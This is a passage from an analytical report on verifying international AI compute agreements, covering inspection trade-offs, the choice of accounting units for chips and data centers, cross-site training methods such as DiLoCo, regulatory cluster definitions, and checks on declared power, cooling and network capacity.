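Here, λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the watcher detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two states together gain from the deal, G is what the cheater gains from success, and k is the cost of trying. With invented values of λ = 0.1, S = 10, G = 50 and k = 1, the right side is 4, and the deal can hold only if τ is at least one third.

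If intelligence alone cannot detect violations well enough, the monitored state has to admit inspectors. They raise the chance of detection, but they may also see things that would help the monitoring state in a war or an arms race. Once inspectors see enough, the monitoring state does better by exploiting this knowledge than by keeping the deal. If that point comes before detection is good enough, no deal is possible.

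They argue that Iraq had no weapons program to hide in the 1990s, but Saddam Hussein's government obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it feared that the United States would use them to help overthrow it. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its forces partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks were. But the naval powers agreed to limit battleships, which spies could easily see under construction.

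In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask why the problem is worse for some technologies than for others. They sort 24 technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and by how widely armed forces and the economy use them.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognize | Long-range missiles since the 1970s: limits that satellites could verify | Warships and aircraft: limits verified by intelligence or restricted inspections |
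| Military use hard to recognize | Nuclear technology: intrusive inspections that states could tolerate | Drones, cyber weapons and modern satellites: no lasting limits |

States could tolerate nuclear inspections because the inspections revealed little beyond nuclear activity. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their nuclear industry, but they did not mention any wider military risk. By contrast, the superpowers failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to agree on limits for anti-satellite weapons. Many ordinary spacecraft could be used as weapons, and inspecting them would have exposed other military secrets.

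Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the same "dead zone" as satellites. Their chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) calls proposals for an "IAEA for AI" fundamentally flawed when applied to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most AI products. They expect inspectors would need to see algorithms, training data and plans for using the models. But AI is not one of the 24 technologies they studied, and an inspector who reads serial numbers in a data hall needs none of this.

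States can change how recognizable a technology is. In the 1960s, American and Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used similar launch pads, and the Soviet Union rejected the inspections that the United States wanted. Both countries later put their missiles in underground silos, which satellites could identify, and the United States stopped asking for inspections. Governments might similarly keep their most sensitive AI work in separate buildings.

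*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) builds on both studies and considers a case less intrusive than auditing models. The United States and China would have to declare any training run above a set size in advance and allow monitoring of it. Data center operators would keep tamper-evident records. A joint technical body would compare reports from these records with chip inventories, and would ask for managed access (a visit under agreed restrictions) if something looked wrong. The agreement would only give each side warning of what the other was doing, without capping anyone's AI.

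Even a series of brief compliance reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and chip outages might show how reliable a country's computing is. Better analysis software would help the monitors find a hidden training run, but it would also help them draw such inferences, including from data they had stored years earlier. Daley expects a feedback loop. A state that fears these inferences restricts its data, the other side becomes less certain and demands more access, and the first state's fear grows, so better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach.

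Domestic politics can also drive the loop, because no instrument can measure how much doubt is acceptable. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political choices rather than seismologists' estimates. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

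Daley describes a plausible mechanism but does not measure how strong it would be. Negotiators have also found ways to weaken that mechanism. For the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States devised a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving a Soviet factory was the banned type, without revealing technical details of the permitted ones. Daley wants AI monitoring to have the same property, which he calls "filterability", and to let the inspected side check what the monitors collected and kept.

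Software might do this better than human inspectors can. An article in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, points out that both sides can examine a program in advance and make sure it keeps only what it needs. The nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated a mutually inspected program that worked on private data from more than one organization. In another pilot, rebuilding Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite entirely from open-source components was too much work, so "not all code could be inspected or allowlisted", according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Both trials were also cooperative, and rival governments would try much harder to extract secrets.

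Coe and Vaynman think a neutral inspectorate could in principle remove the trade-off by reporting only whether a state complied. But the United States reportedly penetrated the UN inspectorate in Iraq, as Iraq had feared.

### Whether another treaty is a better model

Some skeptics accept inspections but would not start from the IAEA. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) looked for alternatives in a database kept by the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University in Sweden. During a two-day research sprint, they compared 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties dating from 1959 to 2015. They separated mechanisms in which states inspect each other from those that rely on a new or existing institution.

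Institutions carried out the inspections in 4.9% of bilateral mechanisms and 47.4% of multilateral ones. With 99 mechanisms in total, these percentages imply 3 of 61 and 18 of 38. In the other 95% of bilateral mechanisms, the two states inspected each other. Institutional inspectors used remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of states inspecting each other, but only 21 mechanisms had institutional inspectors, so a few treaties could account for much of the difference.

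Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organization for AI. It would deal with industry as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) does, and would rely on continuous monitoring, like the worldwide sensor network built to detect nuclear tests. It would collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud use, along with readings that companies volunteered. Inspectors would visit the most important sites routinely, and other sites when the data looked odd or a state asked. Some anomalies would trigger an inspection automatically, because states are often unwilling to accuse a country with a powerful protector.

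The treaty count is only weak evidence for this design. It covers what negotiators wrote down, not whether inspectors used their powers or caught anyone. It also leaves out failed negotiations, such as those on anti-satellite weapons, because they produced no treaty. Counting mechanisms also reveals little about treaties without inspections. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspection process, and that the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed the program.

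The number of parties also does not determine which policy to adopt. Another team at the same sprint, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, also found in *Who Watches?* that this number is the best predictor of who inspects. They recommend that governments begin by overseeing AI laboratories directly and build international institutions more slowly.

The OPCW has had serious problems of its own. A separate Lawfare article examines the difficulties it and the IAEA have had in Iran, Syria and Russia. The IAEA also already uses continuous monitoring, which would produce the kind of long data record that worries Daley.

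Horowitz and Kahn would look beyond the IAEA to bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration. These are sensible models for rules on how companies build and sell AI, but they are less helpful for verifying a cap on computing capacity, which requires looking for what a state has not declared.

### Rules that go out of date

The chemical weapons inspection rules of 1997 still largely work because chemical weapons have not fundamentally changed. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on a cycle of 6 to 24 months. Epoch AI has found that the capacity of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since 2024. At that rate, it would grow about elevenfold during a two-year negotiation.

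Algorithms may be a bigger problem than size. Daley notes that developers can make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer when it answers, without a new training run. More efficient training would also weaken any fixed threshold, including the draft treaty's. The agreement could then fail to achieve its purpose even if inspectors verified every declaration correctly.

States do not always update their rules even when they can. Russia has been accused of blocking updates to the export control lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which states coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods. An AI inspectorate would also struggle to hire people who could keep up with advances in AI. IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

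Daley proposes testing monitoring methods in short cycles and revising them, starting before any treaty exists. The experts who designed the monitoring system for nuclear tests worked together for two decades, which would be far too slow for AI. The IAEA's Subsidiary Arrangements can change without a new treaty, which offers some help, but the dispute with Iran over early design information shows how long a disagreement about them can last. Rules about buildings, power and chip counts would probably go out of date more slowly than rules about training runs, but they would reveal less about what the AI can do.

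### The questions in dispute

How much risk a government should accept is a political choice. But supporters of facility declarations, supporters of tracking chips or computation, and skeptics of the IAEA model also disagree about six matters that evidence could help settle:

- Which unit can inspectors account for? A rack, hall, campus or cloud region is useful only if its boundary stays clear when operators move equipment or spread one job across several sites.
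- Can an operator declare power, cooling and interconnect precisely enough for inspectors to check, without giving away valuable secrets?
- Would inspectors notice an undeclared change inside a declared data center, and would they notice it before a prohibited training run was over?
- How much can meters at the boundary show about the work inside, given that training and serving can look alike?
- Can inspectors check the AI work in a building that also houses other customers or government systems?
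- Is it worth declaring some facilities if a state can keep others off the list?

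## Chip, rack, hall, campus or cloud region: which unit can be accounted for

An account of computing capacity needs a boundary, which could be anything from a single rack in a data center to a whole cloud region. The IAEA's definition of a material balance area provides two tests for choosing one: whether the operator can establish what the area contains, and whether every transfer in and out can be determined. The way the agency uses these areas suggests that inspectors should also be able to watch the boundary, and that the total should be relevant to the rule they are checking.

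### Five candidates

| Unit | Can inspectors count the contents? | Can they determine every transfer of chips? | Can they watch the edge? | What rule would the total help check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Yes, if it has a secure identity | Only by tracking its location | Not for millions of chips | A cap, after adding up all the chips |
| Rack | Yes, easily | Yes, but repairs cause many small transfers | Yes, with seals, but a large site has thousands of racks | A very low limit on cluster size |
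| Hall | Yes | Yes, if it has few doors | Yes | A cap, or a limit on runs within one hall |
| Campus | Yes, but stocktaking takes longer | Yes, at the gates | Mostly, though construction moves the edge | A cap, or a limit on runs within one site |
| Cloud region | Only building by building | Only by combining the buildings' records | No | A cap on one provider's capacity |

A chip is more like a fuel assembly than a material balance area. A state can keep a register of chips, but it must assign each one to a place before it can draw up a balance.

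A rack has a definite location, but a large site has many racks. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) reports that a rack in the company's Fairwater data centers holds up to 72 GPUs and draws about 140 kilowatts. A row draws 1,360 kilowatts, which implies roughly 10 racks and 700 GPUs. A site with 200,000 GPUs would therefore have about 2,800 racks. If each rack had its own account, every repair that moved a part between racks would change two accounts. Nuclear operators have similar paperwork, since the IAEA requires them to report "rebatching" when they change the structure or name of a batch, even if no material has left the area.

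A hall is a good place to count chips, but chips that work together may be spread across several halls. Microsoft built Fairwater on two floors to arrange the racks in three dimensions and shorten the cables. A single network connects every GPU on the site, so the whole site is one cluster for computing purposes.

The cloud region does worst on these tests. The provider could add a building to it, or rename it, without moving a chip. The region may also include many buildings with no AI chips.

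### Why size is not the main problem

Measurement error limits the useful size of a nuclear account, but not of a chip account, because chips can be counted exactly. A campus with a million chips takes longer to count than a hall with a thousand, but the count can still be exact.

Computation shared across a unit's boundary limits the choice of accounting unit, because two halls connected by a network can each run half of a prohibited training job without moving a chip. Nuclear inspectors don't have this problem, since reactors at separate sites cannot share a chain reaction.

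A boundary around a hall or campus is good enough for a training rule only if a large job cannot run efficiently across it. That depends on how fast the links across the boundary are and how much data the training method has to send over them.

### Training across buildings and sites

In data-parallel training, the usual method, several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process different data. After every step, the groups average their corrections to the model and update all the copies together, so a slow link makes every group wait.

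Microsoft is building faster links between data centers. Its *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says that the Atlanta site began operating in October 2025 and has a dedicated fiber connection to the Fairwater site in Wisconsin, so that both can train the same model. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory* puts the distance at roughly 700 miles. At the speed of light in fiber, a signal needs at least 11 milliseconds for the round trip. That delay is short if a training step takes several seconds, but far too long for the constant exchanges between chips in a rack.

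Microsoft spread the work across two sites because it could not easily get enough land and power in one place. In its announcements, the company gives 800 Gbit/s as the connection speed between GPUs within a site, but it gives no speed for the link between sites, gives no figure for lost efficiency, and names no model trained across both. The announcements are good evidence that a major operator no longer treats the campus as the natural limit of a training job, but they provide little evidence of how well training across sites works.

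Google DeepMind has instead reduced the amount of communication. Its DiLoCo method, in its basic form, works as follows:

1. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for *H* steps without consulting the others.
2. The group calculates how far its copy has moved: Δₘ = θ(before) − θₘ(after), where θ stands for the model's internal numbers.
3. The *M* groups average these differences: Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δ_M) ÷ *M*.
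4. They use the average to update the shared model, and the next round begins.

Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, divided the model into 24 fragments and exchanged one at each step while the chips kept working. A central program combined the updates from whichever groups of chips were ready, so one failed site did not stop the others.

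They tested this on a 12-billion-parameter model with eight groups of chips: one in the Midwest, two in the South, two on the Great Plains and three in the West. Training ran about as fast as it did with all eight groups in one data center. Data-parallel training across the same locations was more than 10 to 20 times slower. They call this comparison somewhat contrived, because they used only the minimum bandwidth available and a large project would arrange for more.

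They also simulated the link speeds that a 5-billion-parameter model would need. The figures below are for eight data centers and training steps of five seconds. The last column multiplies the 90% figures by 100, on the rough assumption that the data exchanged grow in proportion to model size.

| Method | Chips compute 50% of the time | Chips compute 90% of the time | 90%, scaled to 500 billion parameters |
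|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel | 17 Gbit/s | 37 Gbit/s | 3,700 Gbit/s |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16-bit | 0.21 Gbit/s | 0.59 Gbit/s | 59 Gbit/s |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 4-bit | 0.05 Gbit/s | 0.15 Gbit/s | 15 Gbit/s |

One-second steps would need links about five times as fast. For the real 12-billion-parameter run, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives link speeds of 2–5 Gbit/s. This secondary source describes the speed comparison differently from the original paper, but the range is plausible. Scaling the simulation to 12 billion parameters gives about 1.4 to 7 Gbit/s for 16-bit communication, depending on step length.

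The method seems to reduce quality very little, at least for small models. Douillard and colleagues report that a 9-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 68.0 on text tests and 55.3 on vision tests, compared with 67.8 and 56.2 for data-parallel training. Sending 4-bit instead of 16-bit updates raised a 2-billion-parameter model's prediction error by 0.09%, but cutting them to 2 bits raised it by 32%.

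These models are tiny compared with those Microsoft designed its network for, which have hundreds of trillions of parameters. So the results don't show how much efficiency a leading developer would lose, but they make it hard to argue that distance alone keeps a training run inside one campus.

The set of sites can also change during a run. In one test, DeepMind's team started with four groups of chips and intermittently increased the number to eight, to simulate spare capacity that varies between day and night. Training took 25% less time. A quarterly list of which sites work together could therefore be out of date within hours. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) describes a newer variant that doesn't require all the copies to match exactly after each round. The paper reports results comparable or very close to DiLoCo's, and the variant copes better with communication failures.

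Governments could try to create a boundary that training cannot easily cross. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving a group of, say, 128 chips fast internal links and a very slow connection to everything else. The group could still send text to users. If it produced 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) a second at four bytes each, it would need 3.2 megabits per second. The lowest speed in the table is 50 megabits per second, about 16 times as much, and larger models need more. A determined state could still train across the slow connection by exchanging updates less often and accepting slower or poorer training. The restriction would also prevent legitimate large training runs on those chips, so it suits halls that only serve models.

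### A campus of four halls and a second site

An invented example shows what accounting by each unit would reveal. An operator has a campus with four halls, A to D, each in its own building and connected to the others by very fast links. A second site, 1,000 km away in another cloud region, has one hall and a 200 Gbit/s connection to the campus. Each of the five halls holds 30,000 H100s in racks of 24, for a total of 150,000 chips.

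Suppose operators have to report any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. At the start of the quarter, all five halls work on one run for 14 days at a third of their peak 8-bit speed:

150,000 × 6.6 × 10¹⁴ × 1.21 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations

After the run, hall A sends 2,000 chips to hall B, but only 1,960 arrive. Hall D sends 1,000 to the second site, and all of them arrive. The table assumes that neither cloud region contains any other AI chips.

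| Unit | Number of accounts | How the 40 missing chips appear | Largest part of the run in one account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 150,000 | 40 serial numbers that nobody can find | 8 × 10²⁰ |
| Rack | 6,250 | Mismatches between the records of individual racks | 1.9 × 10²² |
| Hall | 5 | A sent 40 more than B received | 2.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Campus or single site | 2 | The campus books show 119,000 chips, but the count is 118,960 | 9.6 × 10²⁵ |
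| Cloud region | 2 | Same as for the campus | 9.6 × 10²⁵ |
| All linked sites | 1 | The books show 150,000 chips, but the count is 149,960 | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |

Small units are better for finding missing chips. If each hall has its own account, the shortage is noticed when the shipment reaches hall B, but if the whole campus has one account, it may go unnoticed until the next stocktaking.

Only the largest unit, the cloud region, works for the training run, because even the campus account stays 4% below the reporting threshold. Inspectors could still count chips by hall and add up operations across the linked sites, but they would need to know that the five jobs were parts of one run. Five accurate totals of 2.4 × 10²⁵ could also come from five separate models. The job records would need a common label for each run, and someone would have to check that the operator had used it correctly.

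### How governments have defined a cluster

US officials faced a version of this problem in deciding which computing clusters companies should report. *Executive Order 14110* (2023), President Biden's AI order, gave an interim definition that covered machines in a single data center, with network links of over 100 Gbit/s and a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

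The Commerce Department proposed a different definition in September 2024. The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) notes that the proposal raised the link-speed threshold to more than 300 Gbit/s. The wording quoted in Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* also covers machines in different data centers, as long as they are "transitively connected". If hall A has a fast link to B, and B has one to C, all three count together even without a direct link between A and C.

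Whether a facility exceeds the capacity threshold can depend on the numerical precision used to measure it. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision and about twice as many at 8-bit. The threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second is therefore equivalent to about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit precision and 51,000 at 8-bit. Two of the halls in the example, which together hold 60,000 chips, would be below the threshold at 16-bit precision and above it at 8-bit.

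The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues defines an H100's capacity as its 16-bit performance. Its limit of 16 H100-equivalents applies to chips that are in the same location, are connected by links totaling more than 25 Gbit/s, or work on the same job.

A fourth definition ignores the network. A July 2025 order on faster construction permits, the White House's *Executive Order Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, covers a facility that needs more than 100 MW of new electrical load for AI. Suppose each hall in the example needs 45 MW, including cooling. The definitions then give these results at 16-bit precision:

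| Definition | Result for the same hardware |
|---|---|
| 2023 order | One covered cluster of 120,000 chips if the campus is one data center, or none if each building is |
| 2024 proposal | One covered cluster of 120,000 chips. The second site's link is too slow to include it |
| Draft agreement | One covered cluster of 150,000 chips |
| 2025 permit order | One covered project of 180 MW if the campus is one facility, or none if each hall is |

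If the operator upgraded the link to the second site to 400 Gbit/s, all five halls would probably count as one cluster under the 2024 proposal, even if no chips moved. This is uncertain because the quoted wording is unclear on whether long-distance fiber is "data center networking" and whether the 300 Gbit/s applies to one cable or to all of them together. The operator could also split the campus into two clusters below the 16-bit threshold by slowing the links between pairs of halls.

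According to the Federal Register (2024), the proposal had one safeguard against such sudden changes. Companies would have reported every quarter on their current activities and those planned for the next six months. A company that fell below the thresholds would have had to file seven quarterly reports with nothing new to add before it could stop. An operator that split a cluster on paper would therefore have kept reporting for almost two more years.

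All three link-speed limits look too high to catch low-communication training. A 500-billion-parameter model would need only 15 Gbit/s with 4-bit updates, by the rough scaling above. The draft agreement would still cover this case because its definition also includes chips that work together at any speed. But to apply that part of the definition, inspectors would need evidence about the job itself, not just a network diagram.

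A broad definition can also group unrelated companies' chips into one cluster. The draft agreement gives three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building as an example of a covered cluster. If three unrelated companies each rented space there for one of these servers, the servers would count as a cluster even though no company could use the others' chips. Someone would have to decide which company was responsible for the declaration.

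### When small sites can share an account

The IAEA lets a state put many small locations into one catch-all area. Whether that would work for computing depends on the rule being verified. Suppose 50 university laboratories each have 12 H100s. Running at a third of peak speed, all 600 chips together would need about eight years to perform 10²⁶ operations. If the rule sets its threshold at that number, a single account for the group would be adequate.

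Under the draft agreement's limit of 10²⁴ operations, the same 600 chips could complete a prohibited run in about 29 days. A shared account could still record how many chips each laboratory has, but inspectors would also need assurance that the laboratories were not working together.

Sites can therefore reasonably share an account if their combined chips could not be used to break the rule within a useful time. The account should still list the chips at each site, as a catch-all area does for nuclear material, so that inspectors can visit one laboratory without counting the chips at all 50. The group would also need a maximum size, because otherwise a state could keep adding small sites until together they had enough chips to break the rule.

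Scher and colleagues would rather move chips into fewer places than group scattered chips into one unit on paper. Under their draft, a country could not spread its AI chips over so many places that monitoring became infeasible, and the coalition's technical body could order it to use fewer. They suggest that every covered cluster should be within 12 hours' travel of an airport with scheduled international flights. This would make inspection much easier, but it would mean moving equipment whose owners have done nothing wrong.

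### What would settle the choice

The choice of unit depends mostly on the rule being verified. For a cap on computing capacity, governments could count chips by hall and declare the total by campus, and it would matter little which chips worked together. For a training threshold, they would also need an account that covered every site an operator could link for training.

How much that second account is needed depends on evidence that developers could provide. The most useful test would be to train a model with hundreds of billions of parameters across several sites and publish the link speed, lost time and model quality. If training took three times as long as on a single campus, campus accounts would still cover most commercial projects, though perhaps not those of a state willing to wait. If it took only 5% longer, a campus total would be a poor guide to what an operator could train.

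Governments could test the definitions much sooner. They could give two teams the same written definition and the same plans of a real campus, and have each team separately list the clusters, their edges and the number of chips in each. An operator would only have to open one site to the teams. If their lists differed, the definition would not be ready for a treaty.

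## Declaring a data center's power, cooling and interconnect

Once governments have chosen an accounting unit, the operator has to describe it in enough detail for inspectors to check. Nuclear operators do this by filling in the IAEA's design information questionnaire. No international body has issued an equivalent for AI data centers, so the version below is only an illustration. Krawec's proposed hardware inventory would cover part of it, but not the power supply.

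### What a questionnaire would ask

| Item | What it reveals about computing capacity | How an inspector could check it | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site plan | Number and size of halls, room to expand | Satellite images, a walk through the site, laser scans | Security layout, expansion plans |
| Grid and on-site power | The most the whole site can run | Utility contracts, permits, ratings on transformers and generators | Energy costs, targets for sabotage |
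| Power to each hall | The most each hall can run | Trace the cables and read the ratings | How the operator divides the site among projects |
| Heat-removal capacity | How much power a hall can use continuously | Count chillers, pumps and towers, and read their ratings | Cooling design |
| Rack types | Power and chips per rack | Open a random sample | Suppliers, custom hardware |
| Chip counts | Peak computing capacity | Serial numbers, delivery records | The company's position against its rivals |
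| Network layout | How many chips can work on one job | Count switch ports and trace a sample of cables | Cluster design, perhaps training methods |
| External links | Whether the site can share a job with others | Inspect the rooms where cables enter, and carrier contracts | Partner sites, routes an attacker could cut |

The site plan and total power supply are hard to keep secret because anyone can buy a satellite image and many local governments publish permits. Chip counts and network layouts are much more sensitive, because a rival could use them to estimate how large a model the company can train and how quickly. Detailed power and cable plans would also help a saboteur.

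A data center operator could keep its network diagrams on a sealed computer in its own office, as at Rokkasho, so inspectors would not have to take them away. The written declaration could then give only totals, such as the number of chips and network ports in each hall.

The form would have to define "power" carefully. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), which covers data center reporting, distinguishes "installed" IT power demand from "rated" load. Installed demand is the sum of the nominal demand of the equipment in the room, and rated load is the most that the power and cooling systems can support. EU operators may report the rated figure if they cannot determine the installed one. Arms inspectors would want both, because the difference shows how much power and cooling capacity is left for more chips.

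### From megawatts to chips

Suppose an operator declares that a hall has a 50 MW electricity supply, including the power for its cooling. Epoch AI's *Methodology* provides most of what an inspector would need to convert this figure into a number of chips.

The first adjustment is for overhead. Peak power usage effectiveness (peak PUE) is a facility's total power capacity divided by its IT power capacity. Epoch assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better evidence. Some of the IT power goes to equipment outside the AI servers, so Epoch divides by a further 1.14.

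The example assumes Microsoft's 140-kilowatt Fairwater racks, with 72 GPUs each, and counts each GPU as 2.5 H100-equivalents.

| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Declared supply | 50 MW | 50 MW |
| Divide by a peak PUE of 1.4 or 1.2 | 35.7 MW | 41.7 MW |
| Divide by 1.14 | 31.3 MW | 36.5 MW |
| Divide by 140 kW per rack | 224 racks | 261 racks |
| Multiply by 72 GPUs | 16,100 GPUs | 18,800 GPUs |
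| Multiply by 2.5 | 40,300 H100-equivalents | 47,000 H100-equivalents |

This is about 1,130 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power. Epoch's figures for the first cluster at Colossus 2 give about 1,160, although the two calculations share some assumptions.

The range is fairly narrow because the example assumes that the inspector knows the type of rack. Without that information, the uncertainty is much larger:

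| Equipment in the hall | H100-equivalents per MW of IT power | Capacity of the hall |
|---|---|---|
| H100s | About 820 | 29,000–34,000 |
| The 72-GPU racks above | About 1,130 | 40,000–47,000 |
| The mix of Google chips that Epoch projects for Omaha in late 2028 | About 2,290 | 82,000–95,000 |

The H100 row is a rough estimate, calculated by multiplying the chip's 700 watts by 1.74, a combined factor that Epoch uses for servers from makers other than Nvidia. The last row comes from Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026), which projects 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 MW at Google's site in Nebraska. The site now has an estimated 199,000 on 237 MW, or about 840 per megawatt. By this projection, its computing capacity will grow more than fourfold while its IT power grows by two-thirds.

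An inspector who knows only the power supply therefore faces a range of 29,000 to 95,000 H100-equivalents. The assumed overhead changes the estimate by 17%, and the assumed chip changes it by a factor of almost three. If the operator will declare only one more fact about the hall, the chip type is the most useful. Because the estimate depends so heavily on the chip, a declaration in megawatts would also go out of date whenever the operator replaced its chips, even if the electricity supply stayed the same.

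The calculation also assumes a full hall. Suppose the operator declares 230 racks, which hold 16,560 GPUs and, by the same factors, need 36.7 MW of IT power. If the hall is rated for 41.7 MW, the operator could add about 31 racks, or 5,600 H100-equivalents, without upgrading the power supply. It could add even more by limiting the power each chip draws, though the chips would run more slowly. The power figure therefore gives a good estimate of the hall's capacity, but inspectors still have to look inside to learn what is installed.

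### Checking the figures against each other

Because the cooling system has to remove the heat from the equipment, it offers a second estimate of a hall's IT power. Suppose the operator of the 230-rack hall declares 12 chillers, each able to remove 3.5 MW of heat, with one kept as a spare. The other 11 can remove 38.5 MW. If power supplies, lighting and the like add 5% to the heat from the IT equipment, then:

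38.5 MW ÷ 1.05 ≈ 36.7 MW of IT power

This agrees with the rack count. It also narrows the estimate from the electricity supply, which allowed anything from 35.7 to 41.7 MW.

Suppose inspectors find 16 chillers. With one as a spare, these could support 50 MW of IT power. At a peak PUE of 1.2, the hall would then need at least 60 MW in total, but the declared supply is 50 MW. Either the cooling system is larger than the hall needs, or the hall has a power supply that the operator did not declare. The extra 13.3 MW of IT power could run about 6,000 more GPUs, or 15,000 H100-equivalents.

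The operator may have an innocent reason, such as having bought chillers for a later expansion or wanting more spares than it declared. Inspectors could ask for the purchase orders and construction plans, and follow the power cables. They would also need to know the conditions under which each chiller was rated. According to Epoch AI, specifications suggest that a chiller's actual capacity can be anywhere from half to twice what Epoch's model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. The form should therefore ask for capacity at stated outdoor and coolant temperatures.

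Too little cooling would also be a warning sign. The operator might have overstated the hall's capacity, or might be sending heat somewhere the declaration omits, such as a river or a district heating network.

Inspectors can also compare the number of GPUs with the number of ports on the network that joins the racks. If each GPU needs one port, the hall needs 16,560. If inspectors found 22,000, about 5,400 would be unexplained. This would be weak evidence alone, because operators buy spare ports and some designs use several per chip. Together with four extra chillers, it would justify a careful search for undeclared racks.

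Network data also help show whether the chips can work together, which power and cooling data cannot show. The hall is one cluster of 16,560 GPUs if the links between racks are fast, but closer to 230 separate machines if they are slow.

External links are harder to interpret because a busy site might need more than 15 Gbit/s just to serve its users, and that may be enough to train a large model jointly with other sites. The operator should declare where each link goes as well as its speed. It should also list unused fibers, since it could start using them later without digging. A private line to another AI site would not prove joint training, because companies also use such lines for backups, but it would show inspectors which two sites to examine together.

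None of these checks would find a small diversion. One percent of the GPUs in the example hall is about 166 GPUs, or 410 H100-equivalents. That share is less than the uncertainty in the cooling figures, but about 26 times the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. To enforce a limit that low, inspectors would have to count chips. Power, cooling and network data are better suited to finding a hidden row or hall.

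### The EU's reporting scheme

The European Union already collects some of this information. A 2024 European Commission regulation requires operators of data centers with at least 500 kW of installed IT power to report to a European database every year, either directly or through a national scheme. The reports are meant to inform energy policy by showing how efficiently data centers use energy and water. The regulation does not provide for inspections.

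The 500 kW threshold is low for a modern AI site. By the conversion above, it would power about three racks, or 560 H100-equivalents. Even so, a site just below the threshold could hold about 35 times the draft treaty's limit.

| Questionnaire item | What EU operators report |
|---|---|
| Site plan | Municipality, total floor area and computer room area |
| Power | Installed IT power, yearly energy use of the site and its IT equipment, energy from backup generators, spare capacity in the electrical system |
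| Cooling | Water use, coolant temperature, refrigerants, reused heat, spare capacity in the cooling system, but not total heat-removal capacity |
| Racks and chips | A benchmark score for servers and the total storage capacity, but no rack types or AI chip counts |
| Network inside the site | Nothing |
| External links | Bandwidth in and out, and total traffic each year |

Some of the details would suit a verification scheme. Operators measure total energy where each supply, including any backup, enters the data center. They must also keep records of their measurement points and devices for at least ten years, which would help a later auditor. Each data center on a shared campus needs its own report.

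However, yearly totals would be too coarse to check compliance with a training rule. The EU form asks for traffic in exabytes per year, and a 100-day training run that sent data to another site at 15 Gbit/s would add only about 0.016 exabytes. A busy cloud site's ordinary traffic could easily hide that amount.

Reports on individual data centers are confidential. The Commission can see all of them, and each member state can see those for its own territory. The public sees only national and EU totals and averages. Nuclear declarations are handled similarly, but many data center operators did not report at all.

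EY and Borderstep's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability* (2025), a study for the Commission, examined the first round, which covered 2023. It counted reports from 770 data centers, an estimated 35% of the total. Germany had 335 of them, or 73% of its estimated total, while Ireland had 18, or 15%. Six member states had no usable reports. The true response rate is uncertain because no country could supply a complete count of its data centers, and only 608 of the 770 reports came from sites above the EU threshold. An inspectorate starting from such a list would have to spend much of its effort finding the missing sites.

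The reports also contained errors. The average installed IT power was 17,075 kW, but the median was only 1,287 kW. Probably a few operators entered the wrong number or used the wrong unit, though a few very large sites could explain some of the gap. Equipment drawing 17,075 kW all year would use about 150 million kWh, but the reported average for IT equipment was 15.5 million, which would mean the equipment ran at about a tenth of its nominal power. The medians imply a much more believable 48%. EY and Borderstep suspected outliers or confused units in some of the other figures, and people they interviewed said the average for backup generators was far from reality.

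Simple arithmetic can expose such mistakes, but a deceptive operator could make the numbers agree. Inspectors would need to compare the numbers with something the operator doesn't control, such as the utility's bills.

Reporting remained patchy even in the Netherlands, which published its data in more detail than any other member state. The Uptime Institute (2025), which advises the data center industry, found that 27% of the reporting facilities there, which held 48% of the reported floor space, gave no figures for total and IT energy use. Confidentiality concerns then compromised the second round of EU reporting, according to the Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026). If operators hesitate to tell their own governments how much electricity they use, they will be much more reluctant to tell a foreign inspector how many chips they have.

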